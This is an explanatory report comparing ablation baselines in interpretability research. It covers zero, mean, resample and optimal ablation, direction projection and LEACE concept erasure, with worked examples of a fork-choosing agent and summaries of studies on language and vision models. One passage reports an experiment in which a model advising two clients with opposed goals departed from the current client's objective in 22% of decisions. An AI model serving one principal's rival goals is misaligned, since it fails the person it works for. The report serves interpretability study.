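# Zero, mean and resample ablation as definitions of removing a representation

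## What it means to ablate part of a network

A neural network takes in numbers that represent its input, such as the words of a prompt or the pixels of a maze, and multiplies and adds them in layer after layer. It then outputs probabilities for the next word if it is a language model, or for the next move if it controls an agent. The numbers that a part of the network produces on a particular input are that part's activations. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks do what they do, often study a part by ablating it. They overwrite its activations while the network runs and see how the output changes. If an agent then stops heading for its target, the part presumably had something to do with the target.

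McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compare ablation to neuroscience, where damage to a brain region serves as evidence of what that region does. A surgeon can remove tissue and leave a gap, but a researcher who removes an activation has to put another value, called the baseline, in its place, because the next layer of the network needs a number there. Common baselines are zero, an average of the part's activations, an activation taken from another input, and a constant found by optimisation. Different baselines can lead to very different conclusions about the same part.

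### How later layers read what earlier ones write

Most current language models are transformers, and most interpretability work on them uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). For each token (a word or piece of a word), the network keeps one list of numbers, called the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. A layer reads from the list by taking weighted sums of its entries and writes to it by adding its own result. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A later layer receives only this total, with no record of what each earlier layer contributed.

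One can picture such a list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. If an early layer adds three times some fixed arrow d to the stream, a later layer whose reading weights line up with d picks up the 3, plus whatever other layers wrote along d. A layer whose reading weights are perpendicular to d picks up none of this. The line along d is called a direction, and researchers often suppose that a network encodes a feature of the input, such as which side a target is on, along one direction.

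The smallest piece that reads and writes is a single unit, or neuron. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) denotes unit u's row of reading weights by w_u and its column of writing weights by c_u. When the layer's input is z, the unit's activation is a_u = φ(w_u · z), where φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the unit adds a_u times c_u to the layer's output. The reading weights determine which inputs activate the unit, and the writing weights determine what it then contributes. Oskin's main model is small by current standards but has 3,072 such units in each of its twelve layers.

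Transformers also contain attention heads, which move information from one token to another. A head computes a key and a value for each earlier token and a query for the current one. It scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. A component is any part of a network whose output a researcher can overwrite, such as a head, a unit, a whole layer or a direction. In networks that process images, the equivalent of a unit is a channel, which is a grid of activations with one number for each region of the picture. Channels are components too.

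### Overwriting a component

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a notation that covers all the variants. M(x) is the model's prediction on input x, A(x) is the activation of component A on that input, and M_A(x, a) is the prediction when A has the value a instead. To find M_A(x, a), one computes everything before A as usual, replaces A's value with a, and computes everything after A from the resulting values. The weights do not change, and the replacement does not carry over to the next run. Causal theory calls this operation a hard intervention, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define as replacing the mechanism behind a variable with a constant function.

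When an ablation replaces A with a substitute a, everything downstream of A responds to a. The ablation therefore measures the network's response to the substitute, which equals the effect of A's absence only if the substitute acts as an absence would.

For Oskin's unit, zero looks like a natural choice, since setting a_u to zero drops the term a_u c_u from the sum. Setting other parts of the same network to zero can have a different effect. In *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026) had the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct advise two clients with opposed goals in one continuous conversation. The model departed from the current client's objective in 22% of the decisions it had got right when serving that client alone. They then zeroed the model's stored keys or values for the tokens that stated the other client's goal. Both operations are zero ablations of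 the same tokens, but only zeroing the values removes the tokens' contribution. A zeroed value adds nothing to the head's output when the head attends to the token. A zeroed key gives the token a score of 0, and because the head exponentiates scores to get attention weights, the token still receives a weight proportional to exp(0) = 1. If its score was negative before, its share of attention goes up. Zeroing the values across layers 12 to 20 shifted the model's preference towards the current client by 0.704 (in log-probability, relative to the competitor's option), and zeroing the keys shifted it by 0.464.

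### Four baselines and a measure of damage

In Li and Janson's notation the four standard baselines are:

- **Zero ablation:** M_A(x, 0).
- **Mean ablation:** M_A(x, E[A(X′)]), where E[A(X′)] is the average activation over a chosen set of inputs, the reference distribution.
- **Resample ablation:** M_A(x, A(X′)), where X′ is a single input drawn at random from the reference distribution, independently of x.
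- **Optimal ablation:** M_A(x, a*), where a* is the constant a that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))], the average loss L of the ablated model measured against the intact one.

No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it step by step using gradient descent, the method used to train networks.

In all four ablations, the written value does not depend on x, so the component no longer gives the rest of the network any information about the current input. Counterfactual ablation deliberately keeps some dependence on x. It writes in A(π(x)), where π(x) is a version of x that differs only in the feature under study, so everything else about x stays available.

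The choice of reference distribution can affect whether the mean still carries information about a particular prompt. Li and Janson averaged activations separately at each position in the prompt, but they pooled the late positions because their prompts had different lengths. Without pooling, the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would have been that prompt's own activation, which would have identified the prompt.

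To compare ablations one needs a number for the damage. Li and Janson's is the ablation loss gap, the loss of the ablated model minus the loss of the intact one:

Δ = E[L(M_ablated(X), M(X))] − E[L(M(X), M(X))]

For L they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under the intact model and its probability under the ablated model, averaged over outcomes weighted by the intact model's probabilities. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows without limit as the ablated model's probability for an outcome the intact model considers possible approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. With this choice of L, the second term of Δ is zero because it compares the intact model with itself.

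This report compares an ablated model's behaviour with the original model's behaviour. Many studies compare both models with the correct answers instead, so the ablated model can score higher than the original and the gap between their scores can be negative. The original model's behaviour seems the better standard for a question about goals, because an agent may pursue something that nobody would mark as correct.

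### An agent at a fork

Suppose an agent has to turn left or right, and its target is on either side equally often. One of its activations, g, is 2 when the target is on the left and 6 when it is on the right. The rest of the network goes right with probability sigmoid(2(g − 4)), where sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The intact agent goes to the correct side about 98% of the time. Ablating g has these effects:

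| Value written for g | Chance of going right, target left | Chance of going right, target right | Average KL loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact agent) | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0 |
| Zero: 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 3.91 |
| Resample: 2 or 6 at random | 1.8% or 98.2% | 1.8% or 98.2% | 1.93 |
| Mean: 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Optimal: 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |

Zero ablation sends the agent left on every input, with a higher probability than any real input produces. The formula multiplies out to sigmoid(2g − 8). Training fitted the −8 to a g that is always 2 or 6, so setting g to zero leaves only the −8. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as "an arbitrary value to the model", and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) states that it can convey "a strong idiosyncratic signal", which here is "far left". The loss is 7.77 nats when the target is on the right but only 0.05 when it is on the left,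 so someone who tested the agent with left-hand targets alone would conclude that g hardly matters.

Resample ablation leaves the agent as decisive as before. Half the time, the replacement activation comes from an input with the target on the same side, and nothing changes. The other half of the time, the agent confidently goes the wrong way and its loss rises by 3.86 nats, so the average increase is 1.93 nats.

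With g at 4, the agent is equally likely to go left or right. Fixing g at any constant makes it go right with the same probability on every input, and the average KL loss is lowest when that probability equals the intact agent's overall rate of going right, which is one half. So 4 is the optimal constant as well as the mean, but only because the two sides are equally common. If the target were on the right three times out of four, the mean would be 5, the agent would go right 88% of the time, and the loss would be 0.55. The optimal constant would be about 4.53, at which the agent would go right 74% of the time and the loss would be 0.48. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant when the later computation is linear in the activation and the loss is a squared distance, but the sigmoid here is not linear.

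The agent's success rate does not show these differences because it is exactly 50% under every baseline in the table, whether the agent always goes left, acts on a borrowed activation or flips a coin. The KL loss separates the cases because it penalises misplaced confidence, but only if one computes the loss for each borrowed activation and then averages the losses. Averaging the probabilities first would make the resampled agent indistinguishable from one that flips a coin.

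Li and Janson call the two ways in which an ablation does harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input, and spoofing is the harm from false or contradictory information in the baseline. In the example, replacing the component's activation with a constant raises the loss by at least 0.60 nats. The further 1.33 nats under resampling and 3.31 under zero ablation come from spoofing. Li and Janson give a more extreme example of a model that is completely certain on both of its inputs. Hedging between the two answers raises the loss by log 2, about 0.69 nats, while swapping the two activations makes it infinite.

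### Losing the target and losing the goal

Setting g to 4 removes the agent's information about where the target is, which is all g ever recorded, but leaves its goal in place. The agent behaves as if it had no preference between left and right, yet the computation that turns g into a move, sigmoid(2(g − 4)), is unchanged. It would send the agent to the target again as soon as g held the right number.

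One can also ablate a later quantity, the agent's pull to the right, h = 2(g − 4), which is −4 or 4 in the intact network. The mean of h is zero, so zero ablation, which was so destructive when applied to g, now gives 50% and a loss of 0.60. On every input the agent moves as it does when g is held at 4, so its moves alone can't show which ablation was applied. With h zeroed, g still records where the target is but no longer affects the agent's moves. If another part of the network also read g, say to report the target's position in words, the report would stay accurate when h is zeroed and fail when g is held at 4.

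Real networks rarely divide into such clearly separate parts. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network in which eleven channels track the position of the target. It is debatable whether such channels are part of the goal or only supply information to it, because a tendency to move towards a target has to include some record of the target.

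Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) present evidence that the distinction matters in a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B steer through grids towards a goal square, and trained a separate small network to decode from the model's activations a map of where it represented itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. In those cases the model was apparently pursuing the goal using a mistaken map, which would have looked like weak pursuit of the goal if the researchers had only counted failures. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because there are only four moves to choose from and a wrong move will sometimes fit a blurred map by chance. The evidence is also mostly correlational, since overwriting activations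 changed the model's moves only when it was done across all layers at once, and only at certain tokens.

The two-client experiment leaves a similar gap. Gupta and colleagues zeroed the current client's goal tokens at the attention heads that best revealed which goal belonged to which client. The model's preference moved towards the competitor by 0.363 when they zeroed the keys and by 0.511 when they zeroed the values. They measured preference as the log-probability of the current client's option minus that of the competitor's. This difference falls whether the model has lost the information about its client's goal or has started to favour the competitor's goal.

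An ablated model may therefore fail to reach its target for different reasons. It may lack the goal. It may still have the goal but have no information, or false information, about the target. Or its internal state may be so unlike anything in its training that the word "goal" hardly applies. Only the first case shows how a system would behave without the goal, and the question is whether replacing a representation with zero, a mean, an activation from another input or an optimised constant ever produces that case.

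## The case for setting the part to zero

A head or feed-forward layer that outputs zero adds nothing to the residual stream, which continues as if the component did not exist. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the result as the same model with one head missing, and likens the method to a genetic knockout, in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo made a smaller version of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, by deleting the weights of components it did not need. Deleting a head's weights (about 197,000 numbers) has the same effect as zeroing its output. To get the effect of mean ablation, they also had to add the head's average output back as a fixed term.

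The equivalence holds only if an attention head's output is zeroed before the output projection, the shared matrix that mixes the results of a layer's heads. Zeroing a block of numbers after that matrix removes part of every head's contribution. On a copying task, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.057) between the heads' effects measured by zeroing before the projection and by zeroing after it. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

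### Removing what never varies

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that become important when models learn to reason, splits a component's output on input x into two terms:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the part's average activation over inputs, and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on input x. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Zero ablation therefore suits the question of what a network needs to produce a behaviour from scratch, because it doesn't leave even the constant μ in place.

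This matters for goals because an agent may have the same goal on every input. Suppose the agent at the fork has another component, k, that always outputs 2, and that it goes right with probability sigmoid(k(g − 4)). It behaves exactly as before, but k now sets how strongly the target attracts it. The mean of k, every resampled value and the optimal constant are all 2, so those ablations change nothing. Setting k to zero is the only standard ablation that shows k matters, because it makes the agent go left or right with equal probability wherever the target is, even though g still records the target's position.

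Zero ablation also needs no reference distribution, which can be hard to choose. Prompts built from one template line up word for word, so averaging at each position makes sense. But long solutions to mathematics problems differ in length, content and stage of reasoning, so it is unclear what to average. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, the researchers mean-ablated two sets of five heads in a small reasoning model, one that their analysis had tied to reasoning and one that it had not. Both ablations lowered the score on competition problems from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation produced such similar scores for the two sets, the researchers switched to zero ablation. They interpret a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them. The pilot alone doesn't show that zero ablation was right and mean ablation wrong, since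 the two sets might matter equally.

A study of grammar gives better evidence that zeroing can distinguish units that matter to a task from random ones. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the 1% of units in seven language models that responded most to a given grammatical contrast. Zeroing those units lowered the models' accuracy at preferring grammatical sentences by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for randomly chosen units. Replacing activations with a mean lowered accuracy by 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones, so most of that damage came from overwriting any units at all. However, the mean was apparently a single number averaged over all units in all layers, which is cruder than giving each unit its own mean.

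Zero ablation can also remove one step of a computation and leave the rest working. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes prompts in which the answer to every sum is one too high, so a model that follows the pattern answers 3 + 3 with 7. When the researchers zeroed the heads responsible for the extra 1, the model stopped giving such answers and got 100% on ordinary addition. Two other baselines, one of them the mean, gave the same result. Zeroing the heads apparently removed the extra step rather than garbling it.

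### Where zero already means absence

Setting a part to zero is easy to justify when the part is already at zero most of the time. The clearest example is the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, in which roughly 100 of about 16,000 features are active on a typical token. An average feature is therefore off more than 99% of the time, and its value is then exactly zero because the autoencoder sets anything below a learned threshold to zero. The mean would be an odd choice here, since a feature that is 10 on one token in a hundred and zero otherwise has a mean of 0.1, a value it may never take.

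Setting such features to zero does not seem to break a network by itself. In one task from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Zeroing 256 features that mattered in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing the features that mattered most on each prompt, over a thousand of them, lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. But autoencoders miss part of the activation, from 6% of the variance in the first layer to 53% in a late one. The researchers left that remainder in place, so a zeroed feature's information may survive there.

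A similar argument applies to older image networks. Their units usually output zero whenever their input is negative, so the layers that read them often receive zeros in normal operation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated more and more channels of such a network and found that setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting each to its mean. They don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a channel that responds strongly to a few images and not at all to the rest is rarely near its mean.

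Training can also expose a network to zeroed activations. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step, so that the network learns to work without them. This may not prepare the network for the ablation a researcher wants to run, which can zero many activations at once. A head in GPT-2 Small outputs 64 numbers before the output projection, and dropout that zeroed each of them independently 10% of the time would zero all 64 about once in 10^64 passes. McGrath and colleagues describe zero as typically off-distribution unless the network's training included dropping whole layers.

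Dropout makes zero a more natural value, but it also makes a small effect harder to interpret. A network can become robust to random losses by storing the same information in several places, and zeroing one copy then has little effect however important the information is. Morcos and colleagues tested this by training networks on images of digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks lost almost no training accuracy until the share of zeroed units reached the rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on correct labels. If an agent has several copies of its goal, zeroing one of them might change nothing. Such redundancy can also occur without dropout, as McGrath and colleagues found in a model whose later layers compensated for ablated ones.

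### The objection that zero is arbitrary

Most heads and layers do not usually output zero. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites an objection to zero ablation by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who imagines a head that adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. Later layers will have adjusted to the 100, so zeroing the head could do great damage even though its output carries no information about the input. In the small transformer studied in the paper, replacing the outputs of the first layer's heads with their means raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that those outputs hardly depend on the input.

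A defender of zero can answer that it is worth knowing that the network needs the 100. But the network's behaviour without the 100 may have little to do with what the head was for. Suppose the rest of the fork agent had learned to go right with probability sigmoid(2(k − 1)(g − 4)), again with k always at 2. The intact agent behaves exactly like the earlier one, but setting k to zero now reverses the sign, and the agent goes to the side away from the target 98% of the time. In the earlier network, the same ablation of the same constant component left the agent with no pull towards the target. The result depends on how the later weights happen to divide up the constants, and nothing in training makes zero the neutral point.

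Zeroing a part can also change how much the other components contribute to the prediction. Before making a prediction, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If zeroing a head makes the stream smaller, this division leaves the other components' contributions larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that zeroing a head in the last attention layer of a small model had this effect on 100% of the tokens tested, compared with 98.75% for mean ablation and 90.66% for resampling. Zeroing a head that favoured the right answer could even increase the model's preference for that answer.

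Li and Janson measured how much of zero ablation's effect a better constant would avoid by ablating the heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small one at a time on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the loss gap with the best constant was 11.1% of the gap with zero. They attribute all of zero's excess damage to spoofing. The importance ranking of components from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation.

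Whether that attribution is right depends on what one wants to remove. In the agent that goes right with probability sigmoid(k(g − 4)), zeroing k raises the loss by 0.60 nats and replacing it with the optimal constant doesn't raise the loss at all, so Li and Janson's method would count the whole 0.60 as spoofing. But zeroing k also removes the agent's tendency to move towards the target, which is arguably what removing a goal should do. Li and Janson treat a component as absent once its output no longer depends on the input. Someone who thinks a constant can be part of a goal will reject this definition and want to know how much of the remaining 89% comes from losing useful constants and how much from confusing the later layers, but the loss gap can't separate the two.

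In many experiments, the choice of ablation doesn't matter much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and feed-forward layers, and of 0.80 to 0.86 for single neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that matter for one kind of task matter much less for others, and this pattern held under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found correlations between zero and mean ablation of at least 0.988 in five of their seven models, where the mean activation was very close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, whose means were often far from zero. Such agreement supports a ranking of components, but it is little evidence of whether zero is neutral when the mean is not near zero.

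### Projecting out a direction

Researchers often want to remove a direction instead of a whole head or unit. If v is an arrow of length 1 along the direction and h is the activation, then h · v measures how far h extends along v, and the usual formula subtracts that much of v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes ablating arbitrary directions in image networks by rotating the coordinate axes and then setting one of the new coordinates to zero. The formula does the same in one step, so it is a form of zero ablation, and the objection that zero may be an unusual value applies to it too.

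For example, suppose a network has two-dimensional activations, with singular nouns around (10, 5) and plural nouns around (13, 9). The vector from the singular cluster to the plural cluster is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). Along v, the singular cluster is at 10 and the plural cluster is at 15. Suppose also that the network chooses a plural verb with probability sigmoid(h · v − 12.5), where h is the activation.

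| Activation | Singular noun | Plural noun | Chance of a plural verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (10, 5) | (13, 9) | 7.6% or 92.4% |
| v projected out | (4, −3) | (4, −3) | 0.0004% |
| v projected out, 12.5v added back | (11.5, 7) | (11.5, 7) | 50% |

Projection makes the two clusters coincide, so the activation no longer distinguishes singular from plural. But it also moves singular nouns by 10 and plural nouns by 15, although the clusters were only 5 apart. As a result, the network favors a singular verb much more strongly than it does for any real singular noun. Projection also affects a later unit that reads the second entry and outputs zero for negative inputs. Its input was 5 or 9 and is now −3, so it outputs zero for every noun, regardless of the unit's function.

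Adding back an offset, h′ = h − (h · v)v + cv, avoids this. With c = 12.5, both clusters land halfway between their old positions, singular and plural verbs become equally likely, and the later unit stays on. This removes as much information about number as c = 0 does. Methods that erase a concept around the mean rely on the same idea. But c has to be chosen. If it is the mean of a reference distribution in which 70% of the nouns are singular, then c = 11.5 and the chance of a plural verb is 27%, so the result depends on a choice of data that setting the part to zero avoids. The offset hardly matters when the clusters lie on either side of the origin, because c is then close to zero.

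Removing a direction can be quite precise in a real model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) ablated the direction of the correct answer on 116 prompts that the language model Minerva-7B had answered correctly. This removed the answer from 99 of the responses, while ablating a random direction removed it from 3. The sentences stayed grammatical, and one still had a place for the missing name, attributing the Mona Lisa to an artist "named Italian painter".

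### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

In a May 2026 experiment, zero and mean ablation of the same attention head had opposite effects. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find which attention head drives the feature, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 prompts with a repeated token. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, which looked like a simple circuit of one head driving one feature. Replacing the head's output with its mean over those prompts raised the activation by 7%. Mean ablation didn't lower the activation for any head the researcher tested with it.

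The head's average output, μ, accounts for the whole effect. The feature is at 43% of its normal level with neither μ nor δ(x), and at 107% with μ alone. The researcher attributes the drop to the model reacting unpredictably to a head output of exactly zero, which never occurred in training. That may be right, but every prompt contained a repetition, so if head 3 signals repetition, the mean would include some of that signal and mean ablation would preserve it. Taking the mean from prompts without repetitions would help distinguish these explanations.

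The result held when the researcher retrained the autoencoder from two other random starting points, although the percentages come from a single run. It concerns one layer of one model, and the researcher did not try resample ablation. For a different feature, the two baselines gave similar results, a drop of about 30% when the researcher ablated head 6.

### Larger circuits

García-Carrasco and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation across the whole of GPT-2 Small. Working backwards from the last layer, they ablated each component in turn and permanently removed it if the KL divergence from the original model rose by less than a set threshold. The remaining components formed a circuit, a subset that can do a task by itself. At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left more components than mean ablation, and its results varied more between runs.

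Zero and mean ablation gave very different results on a task where the model had to supply the last letter of a three-letter acronym. With zero ablation, only about 20% of the model (excluding the tables that convert between tokens and numbers) could be removed before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33% and kept accuracy at 100%, leaving just two attention heads and all the feed-forward layers.

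They conclude that zero is too aggressive, for two reasons with different implications. First, zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones off-distribution, in which case the extra components are an artefact. Second, some heads do supporting work, such as passing on where each word stands in the prompt. All the acronym prompts had the same template, so this information never changed and mean ablation preserved it. A model that had to produce acronyms from scratch would need those heads, and a circuit without them would be incomplete. The size of the circuit doesn't show which reason matters more, and the experiments covered only three simple tasks in one old model.

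Another task shows how a zero-ablated network can appear to work. The model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Under zero ablation, accuracy rose back to 100% when almost the entire model had been ablated. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that the remaining network output 99 every time, which counts as correct whatever the starting year.

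## The case for a fixed value that carries no information

Replacing a component's activation with any constant, including zero, stops the component from passing on information about the current input. If zero does extra damage because the later layers never learned to handle it, a researcher can look for a constant that those layers handle better. The usual candidate is the component's average activation.

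### The mean as a best guess

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation deletes information that varies across the reference distribution and preserves information that stays constant. If every reference prompt is Python code, the average output of a component that detects Python still marks the text as Python. Mean ablation is therefore suitable for studying one narrow task while leaving general machinery, such as grammar processing, in place, but unsuitable for removing a goal that is the same on every input, like the one that depended on the constant component k.

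The mean also has a mathematical justification, which Li and Janson set out. Suppose the rest of the network is linear in the component's activation, so that its output is m(x)a + b(x) when the activation is a. The intact output is m(x)A(x) + b(x), so writing in the constant a changes the output by m(x)(a − A(x)). If the damage is the square of this change, and the multiplier m varies independently of A, the average damage is

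E[m²] × (Var(A) + (a − E[A])²)

The variance term is the loss from removing the information in A(x), and it is the same for every constant. The other term is the extra loss from a badly chosen constant, and it is zero only when a is the mean. In this special case, replacing A(x) with its mean causes deletion and no spoofing.

Both assumptions often fail in real networks. Suppose A is 2 or 6 equally often, and the later multiplier is 1 when A is 2 but 3 when A is 6. Errors when A is 6 then count nine times as much as errors when A is 2, so the best constant is 5.6, while the mean is 4. Something like this could easily happen in a transformer, because attention heads multiply values by weights they compute from the same residual stream. The later layers are also far from linear, and Li and Janson warn that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor choice.

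Even a mean that is neutral on average can be far from neutral on a particular prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures this with pairs of matched prompts. If m is the midpoint between a component's values on the two prompts and d is their difference, then replacing the component's value with v gives a dose of 2(m − v)/d. The component's own two values have doses of 1 and −1. Suppose the mean over all prompts is 12. For a pair with values 5 and 15, replacing either value with 12 gives a dose of −0.4, well within the natural range of −1 to 1. For a pair with values 9 and 11, the dose is −2, twice as far from the midpoint as either natural value. On this scale, mean ablation is most disruptive for the pairs that the component hardly distinguishes.

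### Erasing one concept and keeping the rest

Replacing a whole activation with its mean removes everything that the activation records about the input. A researcher who wants to remove only the record of one concept can use least-squares concept erasure, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced. It prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept, and among linear edits (with a constant term) that achieve this, it changes the activation least in terms of average squared distance. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write the formula in this form, with h as the activation:

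r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of entries varies together. Multiplying h − μ by Σ^(+1/2) rescales it so that all the directions in which activations vary have equal variance. P keeps only the part along the direction that correlates with the concept, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from h.

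For a concept with two values, such as singular and plural, and a Σ that has an inverse, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

where d is now the difference between the two groups' average activations. The bracket estimates how much of the concept h contains, and the formula shifts h along d by that amount. When all singular nouns share one activation and all plural nouns share another, as in the earlier example, the result is the same as projecting out the direction and adding the mean back as an offset.

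The two methods differ when activations also vary for other reasons. Suppose the first entry of an activation is z + n and the second is n, where z is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and n measures how rare the noun is. Let z and n be independent, with averages of zero and variances of 1 and 4. The group averages differ only in the first entry, so projecting out that direction and restoring the mean gives (0, n). This removes the noun's number, but also the information about rarity in the first entry. Least-squares erasure gives (n, n), because it uses the second entry to determine how much of the first is due to rarity. A later layer that reads rarity from the first entry can still do so. The average squared change to the activation is 1 for least-squares erasure and 5 for the projection.

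He and colleagues call the guarantee linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept can do better than the best constant prediction under any convex loss. This holds exactly when the two groups have the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because every linear score then has the same average in both groups, and under a convex loss, predictions spread around this average do no better than predicting the average every time.

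The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the formula, and only for linear predictors. If an activation is 0 for every singular noun and 3 or −3 equally often for plural ones, both groups average 0 and the formula changes nothing. A later layer with nonlinear units can still distinguish the groups by the activation's absolute value.

Correlated features cause a further difficulty. Suppose one entry of an agent's activation records whether a lamp is on (w = 1) or off (w = 0), and another records whether the target is on the right (z = 1) or the left (z = 0). The target is on either side equally often, but the lamp is on in 75% of the runs with a right-hand target and 25% of those with a left-hand one. Erasing the target's side sets the second entry to 0.5 and changes the first from w to w − 0.5z + 0.25:

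| | Target left | Target right |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp off | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Lamp on | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The first entry now averages 0.5 for both sides, as the guarantee requires. But it takes a different value in each of the four cases, so its exact value determines the target's side. Among the runs with the lamp on, a threshold at 1 separates the two sides. Before the erasure, this entry was only weak evidence of the target's side, through the lamp's correlation with it.

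He and colleagues proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. When two binary labels are associated, no edit can hide the first from linear predictors both overall and within each group defined by the second, while keeping a linear signal of the second. They then tested 85 pairs of attributes on photographs of faces with four vision models, and information about the erased attribute remained within groups for all four. In a set of chest X-rays, they erased whether a patient had a chest tube. The erasure looked successful in a test on the whole population, which predicted chest tubes less well than a guess from the diagnosis alone, but the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In a maze, the position of a target probably correlates with many things that an agent also records, so checking only the erased direction could also make a failed erasure look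 successful.

### Activations on a ring

The mean of a network's activations may also be a point the network never produces. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around one circle and the months as points around another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with days and months. If day number j is at (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)) and all days are equally common, the mean is the centre of the circle, (0, 0), which doesn't represent any day. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of what networks compute, makes the same objection with a two-dimensional picture and proposes writing in an activation from another input instead.

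Whether setting the activation to the centre does any harm depends on the later layers. If they score each day by how far the activation extends towards it, all seven scores are equal at the centre, and the network gives each day a probability of one seventh. If it previously gave the right day a probability of 1, its loss rises from 0 to log 7, or about 1.95 nats. No other constant could do better, so the centre represents an unknown day well. But another unit might detect that the text mentions a day by responding to the activation's distance from the centre. This unit would switch off at the centre, and the network might stop answering with a day. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that even shifting activations along a single mean direction takes them outside their natural distribution, which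 may or may not be harmful.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested whether natural text produces activations in the gaps between days on the ring, using 16-token excerpts of web text that each end in a weekday. The researchers replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average over the seven versions, which removes any shift that affects all days equally. The remaining activations did not systematically fill the gaps. The preceding text mostly moved all seven days together and did not rotate them around the ring. The natural activations therefore seem to form seven separate clusters whose common centre moves with the context. A mean over many texts therefore need not be the centre of the ring for any particular text, and could lie closer to one day than to the others.

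Setting a unit to its most common activation avoids values that the network never produces. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) call this peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They sort each unit's activations into narrow bins and replace the unit's activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin. They propose that a unit has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving away from this default adds noise. When they ablated a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Resampling from randomly generated inputs lowered it to between 18% and 27%. In a vision model, however, the three constants gave statistically indistinguishable results, and in RoBERTa, with 90% of the units ablated, zero did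 best on accuracy and the peak did worse than the mean.

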